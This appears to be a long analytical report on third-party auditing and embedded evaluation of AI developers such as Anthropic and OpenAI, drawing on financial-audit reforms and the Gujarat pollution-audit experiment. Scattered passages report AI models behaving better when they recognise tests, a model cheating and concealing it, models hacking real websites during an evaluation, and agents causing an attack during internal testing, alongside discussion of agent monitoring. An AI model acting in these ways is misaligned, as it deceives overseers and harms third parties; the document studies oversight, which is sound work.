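The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This is broader than most safety frameworks, which concentrate on the most severe risks. The proposal also covers how a company uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety.

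Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because examining one part in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's contractor platforms are a good example. An evaluator who tested only the biological weapons classifiers might have found that they worked very well, without noticing that they weren't running on some of the company's traffic.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

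- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
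- **Level 3** would take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes. It isn't yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. It isn't feasible yet either.

Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to model internals, training details, governance records, staff interviews, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. In the example of the forty engineers, an auditor at Level 1 might have to accept the company's summary of its access logs. At Level 2, the auditor would want to see the logs. At Level 4, the auditor would also need to be sure that nobody had edited them and that no other copy of the model existed.

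An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its models or software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that the classifiers covered all traffic could lapse as soon as the company opened a new contractor platform. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing slow-changing things such as governance periodically, monitoring fast-changing things automatically, and adding reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

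Internal audit can't give outsiders this kind of assurance, because the auditors work for the company. Publishing more information wouldn't solve the problem either, since many of the details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the public needs independent experts to examine the secret material, and point to the chequered record of companies in other industries that checked "their own homework".

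This argument is about credibility, so it doesn't show that internal auditors find fewer problems. But a thorough internal audit and a token one can produce the same reassuring summary, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could benefit if audits became common.

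### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has made detailed commitments about outside review of its Risk Reports. It describes the practice as an experiment, since no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if Anthropic's removals prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

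The requirement seems not to have applied yet. Its threshold is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress, or models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. According to The Next Web, the company reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The condition about redactions is also incomplete, because it covers information that Anthropic removes from a report but not evidence the company never included or problems it never noticed. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so there was nothing about them to redact.

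In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust received the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The review can be public or private. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers must understand how tests of AI models can mislead, have incentives to be candid, and have no conflicts of interest.

The Trust had not used this power when the August report appeared. The blogger thezvi (2026) was fairly positive about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but wrote that the trustees should at least request a review of the next one.

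Under the policy, Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, which would give directors an independent opinion while they are considering the report.

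Reviewers see the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. It expects to spend some time answering their questions, but it doesn't promise them interviews, system logs or access to the models. A reviewer with only the report could find a flaw in the argument, but would have to take most of the facts on trust.

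Reviewers must assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its main claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether the missing material matters to their disagreements. The policy doesn't ask them to check whether Anthropic followed its own rules, though they may publish concerns about the company's conduct during the review.

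### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before the company adopted these rules. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team all the redacted text, asked both whether the redactions were appropriate, and made some edits in response to their reviews.

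#### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had read a draft of an internal review and the unredacted report, including five passages that the public couldn't see. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

METR (2026) disagreed most about whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

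Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR published its assessments of both versions and recommended reading the assessment of the original. If a reviewer published only its assessment of the revised version, a company could fix the problems the reviewer found and receive a favorable review, and readers would not learn how good the company's work had been without help.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had hacked real websites three times during an evaluation, and the company discovered this only when it searched old records after events at OpenAI. A reviewer who relies on what a company knows about its models can't report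 incidents the company has missed.

#### Automated research

METR's most critical review concerned one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models and were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

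Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey:

- The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability that participants could choose was "<50%". Fifteen people who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was 1%.
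- Five participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but didn't do the same with those who had given the reassuring answer.
- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule out a dangerous capability, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

METR also questioned the argument itself. Showing that a model can't fully automate research doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could greatly speed up the work while people still chose its direction.

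Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR, which saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, learned this only because Anthropic mentioned it in correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and to make clear that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements.

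METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden the fact that METR endorsed the conclusion but not Anthropic's case for it.

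The review's terms gave METR less independence than those in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could veto publication, although METR could reveal that it was conducting a review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants to limit the company to redactions in future. The published criticism suggests the veto did little harm in this case. But if Anthropic had used it, the public might have learned only that METR had begun a review.

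METR started the official review on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April, 52 days later, although Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. The review covered one section and didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that contractors had already gained unauthorised access to in April.

### Did anyone check adherence?

METR's reviews of the risk reports tested Anthropic's arguments about risk, not whether it had followed its policy. METR checked some facts, such as how Anthropic had described the survey results, but it didn't try to establish, for example, whether Anthropic had investigated every report of noncompliance or told the board about each one.

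Anthropic leaves those questions to its regular internal reviews and to the outside review of procedures that it has promised to commission about once a year. The policy doesn't specify who should carry out the outside review or what evidence the reviewers should see, and it doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results. Its rules for reviewing Anthropic's arguments are much more detailed than its rules for reviewing compliance.

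For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also tried a reviewer with broad access but very little independence. It gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft for omissions and misleading statements. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes. Its review found one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Software that can search a company's records this quickly could be very useful to a human reviewer, but outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's model to judge the developer.

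Both kinds of outside review can miss a serious failure like the one on the contractor platforms. METR had examined the February report's section on automated research, but not its two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who checked only procedures could have confirmed that the right executives approved the report and sent it to the board, and still never have asked whether the classifiers were switched on.

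## How internal safety teams work with external evaluators

METR found the flaws in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees partly because Anthropic gave it the questions and described the follow-up conversations. External evaluators nearly always depend on insiders in this way. Employees have to tell them which systems exist, give them records, explain those records, and later fix whatever is wrong. A company can weaken the result at any of these steps, often without meaning to.

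### Choosing the question

The question an evaluator starts with affects which evidence they think to request. Suppose the developer in the invented example asks an evaluator whether its safeguards pass the test of fifty requests. The evaluator could truthfully say yes without seeing the access logs. If the safety team instead asked whether anybody had used the model before the test, the evaluator would find the forty engineers. But a team that believed it had kept everyone out would have little reason to ask.

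Companies often choose what external evaluators review because their own staff know best where they are unsure. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review its experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The experiments tested whether a malicious user could push the model past the danger thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) described the scope as intentionally narrow, with guidelines from OpenAI on which recommendations would count. The narrow scope suited a review meant to improve one set of experiments, but outsiders couldn't use the review to judge whether OpenAI's wider safety work was sound.

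A month later, OpenAI described a looser arrangement in which outside teams apply their own methods to a specific capability. Evaluators who choose their methods may still have little say over what they test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Such a list helps evaluators prepare, but it is unlikely to include a risk that OpenAI has overlooked, so evaluators could reserve part of their time for questions the company didn't suggest.

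### Supplying evidence and checking that it is complete

Evaluators need time as well as access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before its public release, but SecureBio got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators use to disclose their working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment.

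External evaluators find it harder to notice that evidence is missing than that they have too little time. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. The model sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because it suggested the company would probably detect worse misbehaviour too.

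That argument is reasonable if the company shares a fair sample of what happened. METR published its assessment on 26 June. The next day, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation that later led to the attack on Hugging Face, and let the evaluation continue. This doesn't show that METR was wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company can misjudge a warning sign, and an evaluator who is told only about what the company considers an incident may never hear of it.

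Evaluators can check for gaps by comparing what they receive with a record from another source. For example, they could draw a random sample from the raw monitoring records and see whether the company's list of incidents includes every serious incident in the sample. They could also compare the list of models in use with the company's records of computing power.

Even with generous access, external evaluators can lack the time to review everything themselves. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, had three researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable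 than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Investigators with six days and too many records to read have to ask staff where to look. Helpful staff can save them days of searching, but can also lead them to miss the same problems the staff have missed.

### Drafts and redactions

A company that reviews an evaluator's draft can correct factual errors and spot details that would help an attacker. It might also remove criticism, so it matters who approves the final text. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its 2025 review of the gpt-oss experiments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit a later METR summary about Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final version. The later arrangement protects METR better,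 although readers still can't tell what Anthropic changed.

METR and Redwood accepted tighter restrictions when they reviewed the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI let the researchers see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but it accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the building.

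OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether anything was missing, or discount the conclusions that depended on it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

### Fixing the problem

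An external evaluator can usually recommend changes but can't require them. METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments produced 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. That group only advises the company's leadership, so a recommendation could pass through two sets of advisers before reaching someone with the authority to act on it. A developer could answer each recommendation in writing, as management does after an internal audit.

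OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers. But if the company can keep extending the deadline, it can delay an embarrassing finding indefinitely. With a fixed date, the evaluator could publish on time and withhold only dangerous technical details for a short extension.

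Someone then has to decide whether the repair worked. After the summer review, OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the review, so the evaluators assessed a version that was already changing. An internal auditor could test the patches without waiting for the evaluators to return, but outsiders would then have to decide how far to trust the auditor's result.

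### When external auditors can rely on internal auditors

In financial auditing, International Standard on Auditing 610 allows external auditors to use internal auditors' work but doesn't require them to. External auditors must first consider whether the internal auditors are competent, whether their position in the company supports their objectivity, and whether they work systematically and with quality control. If any of these is lacking, the external auditors must not use the work.

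Even when the internal auditors pass these tests, the external auditors must make all the significant judgements in the audit themselves. They should rely less on internal work when it involves more judgement, or when there is a higher risk of a serious error in the accounts. They also have to read the internal auditors' reports, test the work as a whole and repeat some of it. They remain solely responsible for their opinion, even if a mistake in it came from the internal auditors' work.

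External auditors can also use internal auditors to carry out procedures under their supervision, where the law allows it. The company must first agree in writing that these staff may follow the external auditors' instructions and that it won't intervene. The staff can't make significant judgements or check work they were involved in.

In the example of the forty engineers, the developer's internal auditors might compare the access logs with the date of the safeguards test. Because this mostly involves matching dates, an external evaluator could repeat the comparison for a sample of accounts and accept the auditors' results for the rest. The evaluator should be far more reluctant to accept a judgement that research doesn't count as internal use, or that fifty requests are enough to reveal a dangerous model.

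A safety team that wrote the rule and built the safeguards would not qualify as an internal audit function under the standard. An evaluator could still use the team's test results, but would have to treat them as part of the company's claims about itself. It might check them by rerunning the tests with different requests or looking for earlier runs that had failed.

The standard is harder to apply to AI than to company accounts. Under it, auditors should rely least on internal work where the risk and the need for judgement are greatest. At an AI developer, that includes work on whether a model is hiding its intentions, a question on which outsiders often have the least access and the fewest established methods. An evaluator who can't repeat any of the company's work on such a question should say so, however competent the internal team seems.

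### Embedded evaluation

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it hoped to do the work itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument, since the agents caused harm during a test inside OpenAI.

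Anthropic set out its own plan in September 2026 for embedded evaluators, who would be able to watch training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. CNBC (2026) reported that Faculty's staff would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture for this, and the two companies also do other business together.

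Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. It was discussing pilots of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would fund their own work.

"Employee access" is ambiguous because a salesperson and an engineer who trains models can see very different things. In October, METR proposed a more useful standard, the access that an employee studying similar questions would have. For someone investigating how training affects a model's behaviour, that access would ideally include the training code and the company's internal infrastructure.

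Employees also learn things by accident. An embedded evaluator might hear about the forty engineers over lunch, or notice a message from one of them about trying the new model. Evaluators who can see only the documents they request would lose this advantage, since they rarely know to ask about a problem nobody has mentioned to them.

How evaluators report matters at least as much as what they see. If Faculty's staff found a serious breach and could tell only the managers responsible for it, their access would help Anthropic more than the public. A standard would need to specify when evaluators may go to the board, a regulator or the press.

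### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four research organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
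|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; code, training data, unfinished versions of models and approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | OpenAI's common protocol on publication and disclosure periods |
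| **Transluce** | Whether OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception are good and broad enough | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, subject to redactions and with no results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published as the work continues |

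OpenAI chose which training run METR would study. The run uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run and decide how to test the model. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

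Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported, but OpenAI approves them. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees who don't trust managers.

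Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the invented example, an engineer's account of nine days of early use would need support from the access logs or the company. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns which claims Apollo is pursuing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions.

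This right to explain its limits is one of the strongest parts of Apollo's agreement, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls it essential. The researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer had no comparable right to disclose redactions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar safeguard. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends.

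Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. The committee has no publicly known staff of its own, so the findings could help it learn about problems without relying on managers. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The public will learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

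Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessment, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to staff OpenAI hadn't already approved.

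Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Thezvi agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of the promise but welcomed the work, because the evaluators were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access. Both the objection and the welcome seem right, because a narrow assessment can still reveal something important, as long as readers understand that it is narrow.

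In November Apollo called its pilot with OpenAI an ambitious first step, but by early December the scope of the work was in dispute. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. The report is short and includes no direct reply from OpenAI. If Meinke is right, OpenAI has shrunk the assessment by reading the agreement narrowly, much as whoever writes a safety rule can excuse a breach by reading "internal use" narrowly.

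### Advice and assurance

The four agreements serve different audiences. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug models and improve training. Thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than any public report would, but outsiders learn only that OpenAI received expert help, which gives them little basis for trusting the company.

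Apollo's reports come much closer to assurance because they are meant to let outsiders judge specific claims, for example that training didn't reward a model for subverting human control. Transluce intends to inform both OpenAI and the public.

An external evaluator that advises a developer can also end up reviewing its own advice. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader monitoring assessment. Another organisation could test any changes that METR recommended, while METR did the rest of the assessment.

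None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. The closest to such a check is a further assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. If the study compared those decisions with the Preparedness Framework, that part of it would be a compliance review.

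### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company didn't specify what he had said and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's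 intellectual property.

OpenAI rejected these accounts. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had discussed in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The letter had urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

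OpenAI hasn't published details of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. Both may be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have, or OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more strictly against people whose views it disliked.

Either way, the remaining staff may become more cautious. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak, a claim CNBC also reported. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable. An engineer who sees the company's main contact with METR lose his job over unspecified communications could easily decide to give evaluators less detail.

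Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees, so approved staff at least know they are allowed to talk. But the same company approves the staff, investigates alleged breaches and decides on dismissals. It could ask someone outside the team under evaluation to judge whether an employee had said too much. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but an employee shouldn't have to depend on them when answering a routine question.

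Balesni also wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. Evaluators in that position need an ally inside the company, and the dismissals may have made employees less willing to be one.

### Testing by a competitor

A rival company could also act as an external evaluator. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relayed a September report by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Each would get access through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model, and neither would keep the other's data. The companies had not yet completed the agreement.

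In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to make the tests possible.

A competitor acting as an external evaluator has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and less reason than a small nonprofit to worry about losing access. It also has a commercial reason to find faults, and perhaps to exaggerate them. But two companies that expect to test each other again may be lenient. Publishing the tests along with the results would let outsiders rerun many of them and look for either kind of bias.

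Even fair tests of commercial models would miss most of what happens inside a company. A competitor using an API couldn't interview staff or watch a training run, and it couldn't have detected the activity at OpenAI that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

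## What makes an auditor independent

Evaluators from METR, Apollo Research and Accenture work inside developers that chose them and needn't invite them back, so readers have to judge whether they would report unfavorable findings. Financial auditors have faced the same doubt for much longer, and their profession's international code of ethics lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity.

| Threat | How it arises | Example at an AI developer |
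|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | The auditor stands to gain or lose from the result | An evaluator who owns shares in the developer advises on whether to delay a launch |
| **Self-review** | The auditor judges work they did or advised on | The firm that wrote the fifty requests for malicious code audits whether they are a good test |
| **Advocacy** | The auditor promotes the client's interests | A firm that recommends a model to its customers also reports on the model's safeguards |
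| **Familiarity** | A close or long relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | An evaluator has to examine the access logs of a former housemate |
| **Intimidation** | The auditor fears what the client might do | A developer hints that a harsh report would end an evaluator's early access to new models |

A threat is a reason for concern but doesn't prove bias. Under the code, accountants who find one must remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work. A threat can have an effect even if the developer does nothing improper. For example, an evaluator who relies on early access may soften a report without anybody mentioning access.

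### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed how US-listed companies deal with their auditors.

The act bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal audit. This leaves the auditor with less business to lose and keeps it from auditing its own work. A committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee it, so that the managers who prepare the accounts don't choose who checks them. The partner who leads the audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, to avoid becoming too close to the company.

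Congress also created a public overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and to require a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

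Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, which is partly equivalent to appointment by independent directors. But the company selects the reviewers and, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, the organisation under review is allowed to pay the reviewer. How much the act improved auditing is also hard to measure, because Congress applied most of it to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, leaving few similar companies for comparison.

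### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these incentives.

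The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned them at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the readings and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers went back to a random fifth of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits are known as back-checks.
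- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

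Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each would have achieved alone. The results may also not carry over fully to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, so plant owners had good reason to act on an honest report. An AI developer that faces no consequences for an unfavorable report has less reason to change.

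### A worked illustration

A simple inequality helps to explain these results. An auditor gains by shading a report, meaning making it more favourable than the evidence justifies, if

**q × F > p × P**

Here *F* is the value of the future business the auditor could lose, *q* is the chance that an honest report would lose it, *p* is the chance that somebody detects the shading, and *P* is the penalty if they do.

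Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit firm expects to earn $2 million in future audit fees and $3 million in consulting fees from an AI developer. If the firm reports honestly, there is a 40% chance that the developer will take all this business elsewhere. If the firm makes the report more favorable than its findings justify, there is a 5% chance that it will be caught and lose $10 million through fines and lost business from other clients.

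| Reform | Expected loss from honesty | Expected penalty for shading | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% × $5m = $2m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | Yes |
| Independent directors appoint the auditor, which halves *q* | 20% × $5m = $1m | $0.5m | Yes |
| A ban on consulting, which reduces *F* | 40% × $2m = $0.8m | $0.5m | Yes |
| Random assignment and central payment, which cut *q* to 5% for audit fees only | 5% × $2m + 40% × $3m = $1.3m | $0.5m | Yes |
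| Random assignment, central payment and a ban on consulting | 5% × $2m = $0.1m | $0.5m | No |
| Back-checks, which raise *p* to 25% | $2m | 25% × $10m = $2.5m | No |

In this example, paying auditors centrally achieves little if the developer can still punish the audit firm by cancelling its consulting work, so central payment has to be combined with a reform that removes this threat.

Sarbanes-Oxley's other remedies also fit the inequality. A public overseer can raise *p* by inspecting auditors' work and *P* by imposing fines. Partner rotation changes the firm's incentives less, because the firm keeps the client, but a partner in her last year on the account has less future income at stake and knows that her successor will see her work.

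Back-checks work well in the table, but they require somebody to repeat the measurement. An engineer can take a second reading at a smokestack, and a second auditor can compare access logs with the date of a test. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to recheck a judgement that a model isn't hiding its abilities. *p* will probably stay low for such judgements, so who chooses and pays the auditor matters more.

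The inequality measures only how strongly an arrangement tempts auditors to shade their findings. It leaves out conscience and professional pride, and many auditors are honest even when shading would benefit them.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that direct payment is not ideal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had proposed this in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

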